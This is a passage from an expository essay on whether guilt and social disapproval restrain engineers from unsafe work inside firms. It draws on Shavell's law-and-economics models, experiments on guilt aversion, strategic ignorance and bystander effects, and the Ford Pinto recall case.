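# Do guilt and social disapproval restrain individual engineers from unsafe work inside organisations?

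## Guilt and disapproval as sanctions, and why firms may weaken them

Engineers design and approve bridges, aircraft, chemical plants, medical devices and, more recently, AI systems, all of which can injure people who had no say in the matter. Much of this work happens inside companies. The law limits the danger through safety regulations, inspections and lawsuits. Informal pressures also limit it. An engineer who lets a dangerous design through may feel guilty, and people who hear of it may blame or avoid her. Adam Smith wrote about such pressures in the eighteenth century, and scholars of law and economics, who study the incentives that rules create, have since modelled them.

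Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in 2002 that guilt and social disapproval are weaker inside firms, because people there make decisions together and owe each other loyalty, and outsiders can seldom tell who did what. If he is right, a company of decent people can still make dangerous products, and appeals to conscience will do little to prevent this.

Unsafe work here means work that the engineer has reason to think puts others at serious and avoidable risk. This excludes honest mistakes and the small risk that remains in any machine. Restraint means changing one's conduct by refusing, delaying, objecting, reporting or leaving. Unease alone, however strong, does not count. A sanction is any unpleasant consequence of breaking a rule, whether the law, other people or one's own conscience imposes it. Guilt is the painful judgement that one has done wrong, or the expectation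 of that judgement, and it can arise without an observer. Disapproval is the blame, coldness or exclusion that people direct at someone they think has done wrong.

### Law and morality as incentives

Shavell (2002), in *Law Versus Morality as Regulators of Conduct*, treats law and morality as two ways of discouraging bad conduct. Law works mainly through the threat of penalties. Under morality, a person who acts badly may feel guilty and meet with disapproval, and a person who acts well may feel virtuous and receive praise. Guilt and virtue are internal incentives because they arise in the person who acts, while disapproval and praise are external because they come from other people.

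How well either system works depends on the size of the sanction, its likelihood, and who has the information to apply it. In the simplest version, deterrence equals size times likelihood. A fine of 1,000 that falls on one offender in ten deters about as much as a fine of 100 that falls on every offender, at least for someone indifferent to risk.

The wrongdoer always knows what she did, so with guilt the chance of detection is close to one. However, guilt may be too mild to stop a person who stands to gain enough. Disapproval can be far more severe, up to the loss of friends and a career, but it follows only if somebody finds out and responds.

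Posner and Rasmusen, in *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions*, divide sanctions more finely, into six kinds, and give the example of a drunk driver who hits a bus, kills a child, and incurs all six. He wrecks his own car, feels guilty, and feels shame before his neighbours. His employer learns that he is an alcoholic, the child's parents condemn him, and the whole community shuns him. Disapproval, as used here, covers the parents' condemnation, the shunning, and the shame they arouse. The sanctions differ in how many people must know about the act. Guilt works even if nobody else learns of it, and the parents' condemnation requires only that the parents know. Shunning requires that many people know, and Posner and Rasmusen warn that there may be no punishment at all when it depends on many people learning of a violation.

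Shavell uses the comparison to ask which conduct society should control through morality alone, law alone or both. He tentatively suggests that actual practice roughly follows the best division. Ayres, Bankman and Hemel (2025) build on his analysis in *The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame*. A society can save the expense of making and enforcing a law where moral feelings deter harm by themselves, but the harm that still occurs where those feelings are too weak can justify that expense. So if moral feelings weaken in some setting, that setting may need more law.

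### When guilt restrains and when it only hurts

A later model shows what guilt can be expected to do. In the account that Kaplow and Shavell (2007), in *Moral Rules, the Moral Sentiments, and Behavior*, give, a person commits an act if and only if

u > g + v

where u is what the person gains from the act, g is the guilt she will feel if she commits it, and v is the feeling of virtue she will enjoy if she holds back. Guilt restrains through its prospect. If g is large enough the person does not act, and then she never feels it.

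Posner and Rasmusen give a small example of this. A young man can take a job worth 40 to him and, once hired, steal 30 from his employer without any chance of detection. The employer can, however, see how he was raised. If his parents brought him up to feel enough guilt about stealing to outweigh the 30, he will not steal, so the employer can safely hire him, and he gets the 40 without ever feeling the guilt. If he would feel less guilt than that, he would steal, so the employer turns him away. The example, which includes no customers or bystanders, also shows that the guilt an employer has reason to look for in a recruit is guilt about harming the employer.

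Kaplow and Shavell also assume that guilt can be used only to a limited extent. Parents, schools and churches must spend effort to instil it. People can feel only so much of it, because repetition dulls any feeling. And they feel it about broad classes of acts, such as lying or stealing, so it cannot vary with every case.

People can feel only so much guilt or virtue. Only those who break a rule feel guilty, so guilt is best suited to rules that almost everyone keeps, where little of it is used up. The examples given are the norms against queue-jumping and unprovoked aggression. Only those who keep a rule feel virtuous, so virtue and praise work better where few people can be brought to comply, as with great sacrifices for strangers. The model has no firms in it, but it can easily be extended to them. If most engineers in a company would refuse unsafe work, guilt is the right sanction. If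 most would go along, guilt will make many people miserable and stop few of them, so it would be better to honour those who refuse.

Guilt attaches to broad classes of acts, and this matters in engineering too. Kaplow and Shavell argue that guilt has to arise more or less automatically, because if it depended on a complicated assessment of the circumstances, people could reason their way out of it in their own interest. Forging a test certificate is a lie, and most people learned in childhood to feel guilty about lying. Deciding that a thinner safety margin will probably hold is a technical judgement that no childhood rule covers. Guilt is probably weaker in the second case, even for an engineer working alone, although the danger to others may be the same.

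Even the ideal amount of guilt leaves some harmful acts undeterred. In one of Kaplow and Shavell's numerical examples, the gain from an act ranges from minus 1 to 1 and the ideal amount of guilt is 0.5. People still commit every act that gains them more than 0.5, which is a quarter of all the acts, and they feel guilty for it. In such cases guilt makes the wrongdoer unhappy and protects nobody. A central point of Ayres and colleagues' theory is that a rule people keep breaking can add to this unhappiness without reducing the harm.

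Disapproval can also fail as a sanction. Kaplow and Shavell argue that it works only if other people know what a person did and are motivated to blame her, and if she cares what they think. They expect that someone who would feel guilty about an act will usually also feel bad when others condemn it. Other people's motivation to blame her is less certain, because blaming takes effort and can be unpleasant, though the upbringing that makes people feel guilty about an act probably also disposes them to condemn it in others. People sometimes learn of an act without being told, and sometimes only through gossip.

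### Shavell's six premises about firms

The analysis so far concerns one person and one act. In discussing firms, Shavell considers what happens to the same incentives when the act is an organisation's. The argument rests on six premises, which are easier to test separately.

1. A person cannot hide from what she herself did, self-deception aside. Guilt is therefore certain in a way that no outside sanction is. This premise holds for people in general, and it is the reason why guilt might be expected to survive inside a firm at all.

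2. Work in a firm reduces the sense of responsibility. Several people make a decision jointly, or someone higher up orders it, or someone lower down takes a further decision before any harm occurs. An engineer who specifies a doubtful valve can point to the committee that approved it, the manager who set the budget and the technician who installed it. She still knows what she did, but she may not regard the outcome as hers.

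3. Firms have norms of loyalty, and these offset ordinary morality. An employee who wants to protect strangers may have to let down people she works with every day, and she may feel guilty about that as well.

4. Outsiders cannot identify whom to blame. They see the product, or the accident, and know little about who argued for what in which meeting.

5. The firm may conceal who was responsible. This goes further than the fourth premise, because outsiders who take the trouble to look may still find nothing.

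6. Outsiders may punish the firm as if it were a person. They stop buying from it or speak of it with contempt. The blame then falls on a name, and the engineer who approved the valve shares it with thousands of colleagues who had never heard of the valve.

Shavell offers these as conjectures about how firms work and does not claim to have tested them. He concludes that if guilt and disapproval do weaken inside firms, society needs law more to control firms than to control people acting on their own.

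One premise can fail while the others hold. Engineers might feel fully responsible for shared decisions and still be unknown to the public, or a disaster might make one engineer famous while her colleagues keep protecting each other. Some premises also interact. Ayres and colleagues observe that guilt can lead a person to confess, whereas fear of shame can lead her to try harder to avoid detection. An engineer who dreads exposure therefore has her own reason to welcome the concealment described in the fifth premise, and trying to increase public blame could produce more secrecy as well as more caution.

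The conclusion about law also depends on whether anybody enforces the rule. Ayres and colleagues give an example in which an act is worth 3 to the person who commits it, and breaking a law adds 1 unit of guilt to whatever moral guilt the act already causes. If nobody enforces the law, it changes conduct only when the moral guilt is between 2 and 3. People who would feel more guilt than that hold back without a law, and people who would feel less act anyway and feel slightly worse. If a firm lowers the guilt that its employees expect, some of those in the middle range will fall below 2, and a safety rule without inspectors will not restrain them. Shavell's argument, if it holds, is therefore mostly an argument for enforcement. Prosecutors who go after individuals also face the difficulty in the fourth and fifth premises, because they too have to find out who decided. Penalties on the firm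 avoid that problem, but they affect the engineer only through whatever the firm does to her.

### A condition for restraint

The six premises fit into a single inequality in the style of Kaplow and Shavell. It is not Shavell's own. An engineer refuses unsafe work when

sG + pD > B + L

The letters stand for the following:

- G is the guilt she would feel if she were the sole author of the harm.
- s is her felt share, meaning how much of the responsibility she takes to be her own, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it.
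- D is the weight of outsiders' blame, given how much she cares about their opinion.
- p is the chance that outsiders identify her and do blame her.
- B is her private gain from going along: pay, promotion, or simply a quiet week.
- L is the cost of breaking ranks with colleagues, which includes their coldness and her own guilt at having let them down.

The left side contains the pressures against doing the unsafe work, and the right side contains the pressures for doing it. G is not multiplied by a probability because the first premise makes guilt certain for whatever part of the deed the engineer accepts as hers. Shared decisions and orders lower s, and loyalty raises L. The last three premises all lower p, because outsiders cannot see the unsafe work, firms conceal it, and blame falls on the company's name. A fuller version would include the good feeling of having refused on the left side,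 as Kaplow and Shavell do with v.

In this example, an engineer first works alone. Her guilt as sole author has a weight of 10, and she feels all of it. Outsiders' blame has a weight of 4 and an even chance of reaching her. The job is worth 6 to her, and she has no colleagues to offend. When the same woman, with the same conscience, works in a firm, she feels a quarter of the responsibility, the chance that outsiders blame her falls to one in twenty, and breaking ranks carries a penalty of 3. In each of the last three rows of the table, she is still in the firm, but one of these three factors returns to its value from when she worked alone.

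| Situation | sG + pD | B + L | Does she refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 10 + 2 = 12 | 6 + 0 = 6 | Yes |
| In a firm | 2.5 + 0.2 = 2.7 | 6 + 3 = 9 | No |
| In a firm, full felt share | 10 + 0.2 = 10.2 | 6 + 3 = 9 | Yes |
| In a firm, as easy to blame as when alone | 2.5 + 2 = 4.5 | 6 + 3 = 9 | No |
| In a firm, no cost of breaking ranks | 2.5 + 0.2 = 2.7 | 6 + 0 = 6 | No |

Her character and her job are the same in every row. With these numbers, only changing the felt share is enough by itself to change what she does. Making her easy to blame and removing the penalty for breaking ranks are not enough even together, at 4.5 against 6.

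The penalty for breaking ranks and the ease with which outsiders can identify an engineer still matter, because they change how much responsibility she has to feel before she refuses. In the firm as it stands, her felt share must exceed 0.88, which is close to feeling solely responsible. If she faces no penalty for breaking ranks, 0.58 is enough. If outsiders can also identify her as easily as when she worked alone, the threshold drops to 0.4. A company or regulator that cannot make engineers feel wholly responsible might still get the same refusal by protecting dissenters and putting names on decisions.

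In the second row, the engineer does the unsafe work and feels 2.5 units of guilt. Anyone who interviewed her after an accident would find real remorse, but that remorse would be poor evidence that guilt restrains engineers, because guilt did not restrain her.

The numbers are invented and show only how the parts interact. Nobody has measured G for an engineer, and there is reason to doubt that anyone could do it well. *Guilt Used for Lawmaking is Heterogeneous and Dynamically Dependent* (2026), a reply to Ayres and colleagues, objects to models that give everyone the same guilt, because guilt varies with culture and past experience. People are also not used to putting a figure on their guilt, and most cannot predict how guilty they would feel about something they have never done. The reply adds that law itself changes moral feeling over time. It cites a survey in which people who saw nothing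 wrong with heavy smoking said they would change their minds if the legislature made it a crime. G may therefore rise some years after a safety rule comes in, even if the rule had little effect at first.

The inequality simplifies in other ways too. It treats refusal as a single act with a single penalty, although asking for one more test harms an engineer's standing with her colleagues much less than calling a regulator does. It also lets s, p and L vary independently, although signing a drawing probably raises both the felt share and the chance of blame. The felt share matters most because of the weights chosen, 10 for guilt and only 4 for outsiders' blame. If blame weighed 20, making the engineer in the firm as easy to blame as she was alone would be enough to stop her, at 12.5 against 9, however small a part of the responsibility she felt.

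## What guilt is, and when it fails to arise

Shavell treats guilt as almost certain to follow wrongdoing, because people always know what they did, and mentions self-deception only as an exception. The size of that exception depends on what a person must believe to feel guilty. She must believe that she did something, that it hurt someone or put someone at risk, and that it was wrong. Knowing what she did gives her only the first of these beliefs.

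### Guilt and the feelings close to it

Guilt differs from regret, fear and empathy because it requires a person to judge that she herself did wrong, which she can do before anyone is hurt. Suppose an engineer approves a valve she has doubts about, and it later fails and scalds a technician. She may regret the approval, but regret is only the wish that things had gone differently, and she could feel it even if she had tested the valve properly. In *Moral Luck* (1981), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, and who feels terrible in a way that no bystander does. The engineer may also fear a lawsuit, but that fear would disappear if she knew that nobody could trace the valve to her. And she may feel empathy for the technician, as a stranger reading about the accident might.

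Shame is harder to separate from guilt. *Moral Emotions and Moral Behavior* (Tangney, Stuewig and Mashek, 2007) reviews the research on both. June Tangney did much to establish the view that guilt is about an act ("I did a bad thing") and shame is about the whole self ("I am a bad person"). An act is easier to put right than a self, so guilty people tend to apologise and repair the damage, while ashamed people tend to hide or lash out. An engineer who feels guilty about the valve therefore has a reason to withdraw it, but one who feels ashamed has a reason to hope nobody asks about it.

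Miceli and Castelfranchi (2018), in *Reconsidering the Differences Between Shame and Guilt*, distinguish the two differently, with guilt being about responsibility for harm and shame about falling short of the person one wants to be. Either can concern a single act or the whole self, and shame sometimes makes people try harder instead of hiding. They also criticise the questionnaire behind much of Tangney's evidence. Its guilt items largely measure the tendency to make amends, and scores on them have little or no relation to how guilty people feel. Some of the link between guilt and good behaviour may therefore come from the way psychologists measured guilt.

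Miceli and Castelfranchi also distinguish shame from the fear of disapproval. A person feels ashamed only if she shares her critics' judgement. An engineer who thinks that journalists know nothing about valves may dread their articles without feeling any shame. Her dread can still restrain her, but only to the extent that she expects the journalists to find out what she did.

### Guilt before the act

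Guilt can prevent an act only if the person expects to feel it, but she need not consciously imagine the feeling. Someone who refuses out of habit, or simply because an act seems wrong, behaves as if she had weighed the guilt in advance, as Kaplow and Shavell (2001) point out in *Moral Rules and the Moral Sentiments*, which presents an earlier version of their model.

Anticipated guilt is hard to study because the people it restrains avoid the act that would have made them feel guilty. Economists have tried to detect it in games where they can measure what the players expect of each other. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) describes a game in which player A can decline to deal with player B, and each then gets $5. If A trusts B, B can either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die. If B rolls, A gets nothing on a one and $12 on any other number.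 When A ends up with nothing, A cannot tell whether B was selfish or unlucky, much as a customer whose valve has failed cannot tell whether the engineer cut corners or was unlucky.

Charness and Dufwenberg assume that B feels guilty about disappointing A. If B thinks that A puts the chance of a roll at t, then A expects 10t dollars on average, and B lets A down by that much by taking the $14. B therefore rolls if

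14 − g × 10t < 10

where g is B's sensitivity to guilt. The condition simplifies to gt > 0.4. A player B with a sensitivity of 0.8 rolls if she thinks A's estimate is above one half, and otherwise takes the money.

Without any communication, 44 per cent of the B players rolled, compared with 67 per cent when they could first send A a written note. In a version that paid each player $7 if A declined, notes from B raised the share from 25 to 49 per cent. Notes from A to B made no significant difference. Across the two versions with notes from B, 79 per cent of those who had promised to roll did so, compared with 33 per cent of those who had made no promise. This gap probably exaggerates the effect of promises, because players who already meant to roll had more reason to promise it. The rise from 44 to 67 per cent is better evidence, since the players did not choose which version they were in.

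Reputation is an unlikely explanation for these results. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* describes a rerun under a double-blind procedure, which prevented even the experimenters from linking a choice to a person. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals. So at least some people keep their word at a cost to themselves even when nobody can catch them breaking it.

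It is less clear whether they do it to avoid disappointing others. In all five versions of the game, the B players who rolled thought A expected more of them than did those who took the money. In the $5 version with notes from B, the average guesses were 73 per cent and 45 per cent. But a player who has already decided to roll may assume that others expect it. Ellingsen, Johannesson, Tjøtta and Torsvik (2010), in *Testing Guilt Aversion*, told players what their partners actually expected, and found almost no relation between those expectations and the players' generosity. Vanberg (2008), in *Why do people keep their promises*, gave some players a new partner after promises had been sent. The new partner had often received a promise too, but from somebody else. He found that changes in expectations could not explain the effect of promises, and concluded that people care about keeping their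 own promises for its own sake.

Engineers rarely promise anything to the people who will stand next to their valves. The public expects the valves to be safe, but if Vanberg is right, that expectation alone may create little guilt. An engineer who has personally vouched for a valve is more like the players who kept their word.

### Guilt that depends on blame

Some of what people call guilt is really a concern about what others think. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Guilt in Games*, separate the two with a pair of formulas. In words, a person with simple guilt tries to maximise

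money − θ × (the part of the other person's disappointment that she could have prevented)

and a person with guilt from blame tries to maximise

money − θ × (how far the other person believes she was willing to let him down)

where θ is her sensitivity.

One of their examples shows why the difference matters. Cleo has $2, and Ann and Bob each decide whether to steal it. Suppose Bob does not steal. If Ann does, she gains $2 and Cleo loses $2. With simple guilt, Ann holds back if 2θ is more than 2, so θ must be above 1. With guilt from blame, she also considers what Cleo can find out, which is only that the money has gone. If Cleo suspects Ann and Bob equally, Ann receives half the blame and holds back only if θ is above 2. So if Ann and Bob both have a θ of 1.5, Cleo's money is safe when they feel simple guilt, but at least one of them will be tempted to steal when they feel only guilt from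 blame.

Only simple guilt fits the earlier definition of guilt. Guilt from blame works like disapproval, and it weakens when outsiders cannot identify whom to blame, as in Shavell's fourth premise. An engineer may not know which kind she feels until she joins a firm where outsiders will not learn her name.

### Guilt-prone employees

People differ in how readily they expect to feel guilty, a trait called guilt proneness. The psychologist Taya Cohen and her colleagues measure it by describing small private wrongs and asking people how likely they would be to feel bad about committing them. In one example, a shop assistant gives you too much change without noticing, and you keep it. In *Predicting Counterproductive Work Behavior from Guilt Proneness*, Cohen, Panter and Turan (2013) surveyed working adults and found that guilt-prone employees less often harmed their employer or colleagues.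 In *Moral Character in the Workplace* (2014), Cohen and colleagues found that guilt proneness was one of the traits that distinguished employees of good character, who did fewer harmful things at work according to both themselves and their co-workers. The co-workers' reports make it less likely that guilt-prone people merely describe themselves more favourably.

These are correlations, and guilt-prone people may also differ in other ways, such as conscientiousness. A larger problem is that the researchers counted acts such as theft from the employer and rudeness to colleagues as misconduct, but not harm to the public. An engineer who keeps quiet about a weak valve to spare her team a delay could have a perfect record by this measure. Posner and Rasmusen's example of the young man whose parents taught him not to steal has the same limit. There is good evidence that guilt-prone people make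 better employees, but much less that they refuse unsafe work when their employer wants it done.

### Choosing not to know

An engineer can also avoid guilt by not finding out what her work will do. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, tested this by asking participants to choose between taking $6 and leaving a stranger with $1, or taking $5 and giving the stranger $5. When participants could see all the amounts, 74 per cent chose the equal split.

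In another version, participants still saw that they would get $6 or $5, but the computer hid the stranger's amounts. There was an even chance that the stranger's $1 and $5 had been swapped, in which case taking $6 was better for both people. Participants could click a button to find out for free, but 44 per cent did not. Among those whose hidden amounts matched the original choice, only 38 per cent chose the equal split. Many people who would have split the money equally if they had seen the stranger's amounts took the $6 when they could avoid seeing them.

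The average effect across later experiments is smaller. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023) combined 22 studies with 6,531 participants. About 40 per cent of people chose not to learn how their decision would affect someone else, and people were 15.6 percentage points less generous when they could stay ignorant than when they received the information automatically. Some of those who stayed ignorant were probably looking for an excuse and others were inattentive. Those who chose to find out were about 7 percentage points more generous than people who were told automatically, which suggests that generous people are more likely to look.

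*Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (Grossman, 2014) found that far fewer people stayed ignorant when they had to choose ignorance actively than when they only had to leave a button alone. This suggests that it matters whether an engineering test runs unless someone cancels it or runs only if someone asks for it. Striking a fatigue test off the schedule feels like a decision in a way that never requesting it does not.

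These experiments involve a few dollars and a stranger, so the percentages cannot carry over to engineering, but they do show a gap in Shavell's premise. Every participant who left the button alone knew exactly what he had done but not whether it had hurt anyone, and for many people that uncertainty was apparently enough to prevent guilt.

### Excusing what one knows

Sometimes the engineer does know about the danger but feels no guilt. The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that people can hold sincere moral standards and still escape guilt, because those standards affect conduct only when people apply them to what they are doing. He called the ways people avoid applying them moral disengagement, and *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999) lists eight. The engineering examples here are invented.

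| Mechanism | What an engineer might say or do |
|---|---|
| Moral justification | "Every month we delay this ventilator, patients die." |
| Euphemistic labelling | She calls a battery fire a "thermal event". |
| Advantageous comparison | "Our competitor's valve fails twice as often." |
| Displacement of responsibility | "My manager made the decision." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | "Twelve of us signed it off." |
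| Ignoring or distorting consequences | She assumes that somebody will notice the leak in time. |
| Dehumanisation | She thinks of the people at risk only as a failure rate per million units. |
| Blaming the victim | "They should have read the manual." |

Some of these statements may be true. A delayed ventilator can cost lives, and a comparison with a competitor's valve is useful. They become disengagement when the engineer relies on them instead of asking whether the valve is safe enough, and she may not notice that she is doing this.

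Displacement and diffusion of responsibility usually require a boss or colleagues, and they are closely related to Shavell's second premise. An inventor working alone can still use the other six mechanisms, so guilt is less certain outside firms than Shavell's comparison assumes. If conscience is already unreliable in people working alone, joining a company can weaken it less.

Moore, Detert, Treviño and colleagues (2012), in *Why Employees Do Bad Things*, found that people who readily accept such excuses behave worse at work, according to their supervisors, their co-workers and themselves. It is harder to show that the excuse comes before the act. Miceli and Castelfranchi note that people also defend themselves against guilt afterwards, by denying that they meant it, playing down the damage or deciding that the victim deserved it. An excuse invented after the act can't have caused it, even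 if it explains why the person feels little guilt.

### Ethical fading and the Ford Pinto

Bandura's mechanisms all give a person some way of dealing with a moral question, but sometimes she never notices the question. Tenbrunsel and Messick (2004) call this ethical fading, a form of self-deception in which a person stops seeing the moral side of a decision. They attribute it to euphemisms, to gradual change in which each step looks much like the last, to mistakes about what caused an outcome, and to people seeing events only from their own point of view.

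An earlier experiment by Tenbrunsel and Messick suggests that rules can cause fading too. In *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation* (1999), participants acted as managers of factories that had agreed to reduce their pollution. Fewer of them kept to the agreement when there was a weak system of inspections and fines than when there was no such system. With the fines in place, more of them saw the choice as a business decision, in which a small fine was worth risking. Ayres and colleagues assume in their model that a law adds guilt even if nobody enforces it, but weak enforcement seems to have removed some guilt in this experiment.

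The best-known account of fading in engineering comes from Dennis Gioia, who coordinated safety recalls at Ford in the early 1970s. The Ford Pinto was a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire in a rear-end collision. Gioia's office received reports of such fires, and he saw a burnt-out Pinto himself. He raised the problem at a department meeting, where everyone, including him, voted against recommending a recall. Ford recalled about 1.5 million cars in 1978, after he had left.

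Gioia, by then a professor of management, re-examined the decision in *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992). He writes that before he joined Ford he would have said the company had a duty to recall the car, and that he taught his students the same after he left. While he worked there, he felt no strong obligation to recall it and remembered no real ethical side to the case. He attributes this to what psychologists call scripts, learned routines for handling familiar situations. He had many possible recalls to follow and had learned to look for frequent failures that he could trace to a particular part. The Pinto reports were few and did not fit this pattern. He also dealt with accidents constantly and had learned to keep his feelings out of the job.

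Gioia drove a Pinto himself and later sold it to his sister, so it is hard to believe that he privately thought the car was a death trap. By his account, he had no guilt to suppress because he never formed the belief that would have caused it.

Gioia's account calls for some caution. He wrote it many years later, as a scholar of how people think in organisations, and blaming scripts is kinder to him than blaming cowardice or ambition. It could even be a sophisticated form of moral disengagement. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz (1991) also argued, in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, that the Pinto was about as safe overall as other small cars of its time, although it did worse in fires after rear collisions. If so, a careful engineer might have thought hard about the moral question and still voted against a recall. But Gioia claims he did not think about it at all, and Schwartz's figures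 do not affect that claim.

The inequality in the previous section multiplied guilt by the engineer's felt share of responsibility and by nothing else, because it took guilt to be certain. Gioia's case suggests another factor, a, for how much of the guilt an engineer foresees when she decides, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. She then refuses when

asG + pD > B + L

In the earlier example of the engineer working alone, guilt had a weight of 10, the likely blame 2 and the job 6. She now refuses only if 10a + 2 is more than 6, so a must be above 0.4. Because a and s are multiplied together, making an engineer feel fully responsible has no effect if a is zero. Gioia could have accepted that the recall decision was entirely his and still voted the same way.

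### Harm that has not happened

Fading is easier when nobody has been hurt. Most unsafe work injures no one on the day an engineer approves it, and much of it never injures anyone. It is unclear whether people can feel guilty about a small chance of disaster.

Suppose first that guilt comes only with an accident. An engineer who would feel guilt of 10 if her valve killed someone, and who puts the chance of that at one in a thousand, faces an expected guilt of 0.01. To outweigh a job worth 6, the guilt after a death would have to be 6,000. Expected guilt rises little with the size of the disaster if, as Kaplow and Shavell assume, people can feel only so much guilt. An accident that kills 300 people would not feel 300 times as bad as one that kills one. Guilt of this kind is therefore weakest when the harm is very large and very unlikely, which is when engineers most need it.

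If guilt instead comes from taking the risk, the engineer expects to feel the full guilt whatever happens later. Some evidence suggests that people can judge themselves this way. In *Crime and Punishment* (2008), the psychologist Fiery Cushman found that people decide whether an act was wrong mainly from what the person who did it intended and believed. When they decide how much blame or punishment that person deserves, they also consider whether harm resulted. Cushman studied judgements about other people, but if they carry over to oneself, an engineer could feel guilty before any accident, while much of the disapproval would come only after one.

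Ayres and colleagues cite a survey in which people rated texting while driving as more immoral than any other everyday offence on the list, including speeding and running a stop sign. Almost every text sent while driving hurts nobody, so people can condemn a small risk of death quite strongly, at least when the act is easy to recognise and everyone knows what it can lead to. Skipping a compulsory pressure test meets both conditions, but accepting a thinner safety margin, as in the earlier example, does not.

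### Guilt that deters nobody

Texting while driving is common even though it is condemned, so condemning an act does not guarantee that people will stop. Ayres and colleagues call the guilt of people who go ahead anyway an inframarginal effect, meaning an effect on people whose conduct does not change. They count this guilt as a harm with no benefit.

In their example of a law that nobody enforces, a tiny difference in people's moral guilt determines whether the law helps or harms society. The act is worth 3 to the person who commits it and harms others by 6. Passing the law costs 1 and adds 1 unit of guilt for those who commit the act. If people's moral guilt is just below 2, they still commit the act, and society is worse off by 2, which is the cost of the law plus the added guilt. If their moral guilt is exactly 2, the law stops them. Society then avoids a net harm of 3 and the guilt of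 2, so after paying for the law it is better off by 4.

By the same reasoning, an ethics course that makes engineers feel somewhat worse about unsafe work, but not badly enough to refuse it, only makes them unhappier. An engineering firm would do better to make them feel guiltier still, or to reduce what they lose by refusing.

However, the model leaves out what people do with their guilt afterwards. Littering, the example that Ayres and colleagues mostly use, is over once the litter is dropped, but a valve may stay in service for years before it fails. An engineer who felt no guilt when she approved it in March may feel guilty in June, and she can still warn the customer or report the problem, which counts as late restraint. Miceli and Castelfranchi find that guilty people often want to make amends, provided that they admit their responsibility to themselves, but that guilt can also end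 in mere self-punishment. A warning in June would also draw attention to the engineer's own approval, so her guilt would have to outweigh her fear of exposure too.

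## How shared decisions and orders reduce felt responsibility

An engineer who knows that her work is dangerous may still feel only partly responsible for the danger. Shavell's second premise is that firms lower this felt share of responsibility, s in the inequality. They could do so in three ways. Ten engineers may walk past a cracked pressure vessel, each assuming that somebody else has reported it. A committee of ten may vote to keep the vessel in use. Or a manager may order a technician to keep it running.

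Diffusion of responsibility occurs when people feel less responsible for an outcome because several of them could act or have contributed. This feeling is distinct from the fact of whether a person is pivotal, meaning that her choice alone decides whether the outcome occurs. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named a related difficulty, the problem of many hands, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result.

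If the committee votes nine to one to keep the vessel, no single member could have changed the result by voting differently. A member who voted yes may nevertheless feel wholly responsible. A journalist who obtains the minutes will know how everyone voted, but may not know how much to blame each member.

### When anyone could act

Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested what people do when they think others could also help. Each participant, a New York University student, sat alone in a room and talked over an intercom to other students, whose voices were in fact recordings. One of the recorded students mentioned that he was prone to seizures and later seemed to have one, choking and asking for help. The participant could not hear how anyone else was reacting. The psychologists varied how many others the participant believed were listening.

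| Other listeners | Participants | Reported before the fit ended | Average time to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds |

Every participant who thought she was the only listener reported the seizure within the six minutes allowed, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought four others were listening.

The victim did not fare as badly as these figures suggest, because he needed only one person to act. If each of n listeners has a chance P of reporting, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports is

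1 − (1 − P)ⁿ

If five listeners each have a 31 per cent chance of reporting, independently of one another, the chance that at least one reports is 84 per cent. For two listeners at 62 per cent each, it is 86 per cent. A lone listener reported 85 per cent of the time. Larger groups were slower, though. Darley and Latané calculate that after 45 seconds a single listener would have helped about half the time, and a group of five would not have helped at all. Engineers who share the duty to report a crack may therefore each feel less responsible without the public being much less safe, provided that a delay in reporting it is not dangerous.

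There are three possible reasons why each person is less likely to help when in a group. Responsibility for helping is spread across the group, so each person expects less guilt. Blame is also spread, so each person expects less disapproval. Finally, someone else may already have gone for help, making a second report unnecessary. The experiment cannot show which of these reasons explain the decline, and the third has nothing to do with conscience.

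The participants who never reported the fit seemed, if anything, more upset than those who had gone for help. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané believe that they were still undecided, torn between the guilt and shame of doing nothing and the fear of overreacting or ruining the experiment. They gained nothing by staying put, so they had little reason to look for an excuse. When asked, they said that the presence of others had made no difference to them, but the figures show that it had. An engineer who says that working in a team has never affected her sense of responsibility may also be sincere but mistaken.

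The original experiment had small groups, but many others followed. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest effect. The effect was weaker when the situation was dangerous and when the bystanders were not strangers to each other. Fischer had tested the effect of danger in an earlier experiment, described in The Psychologist, in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When he was small and thin, 50 per cent of people who were alone went to help her, compared with 6 per cent of those who were with someone else. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44 and 40 per cent.

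Bystanders outside the laboratory are often even more likely to help. Philpot, Liebst, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Would I Be Helped?*, studied security-camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. But a street fight is easy to recognise as an emergency. A crack that may grow over the next five years is more like the case of the small thin man, where the presence of others mattered most.

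### When several people decide together

Bystanders can excuse themselves by thinking that someone else will help. People who decide as a group may excuse themselves by thinking instead that someone else will do the harm whatever they themselves choose.

In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, a choice between receiving €10 and saving the life of a healthy young mouse. Those who took the money knew a laboratory would gas the mouse and had seen a video of mice dying this way. The mice were surplus animals that laboratories would otherwise have killed, but the participants learned this only afterwards.

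Some participants decided alone about one mouse, and 46.0 per cent of them took the money. The others decided in groups of eight about eight mice, without talking to each other. If even one member took the money, all eight mice died. In the groups, 58.6 per cent of participants took the money, and the mice died in every group.

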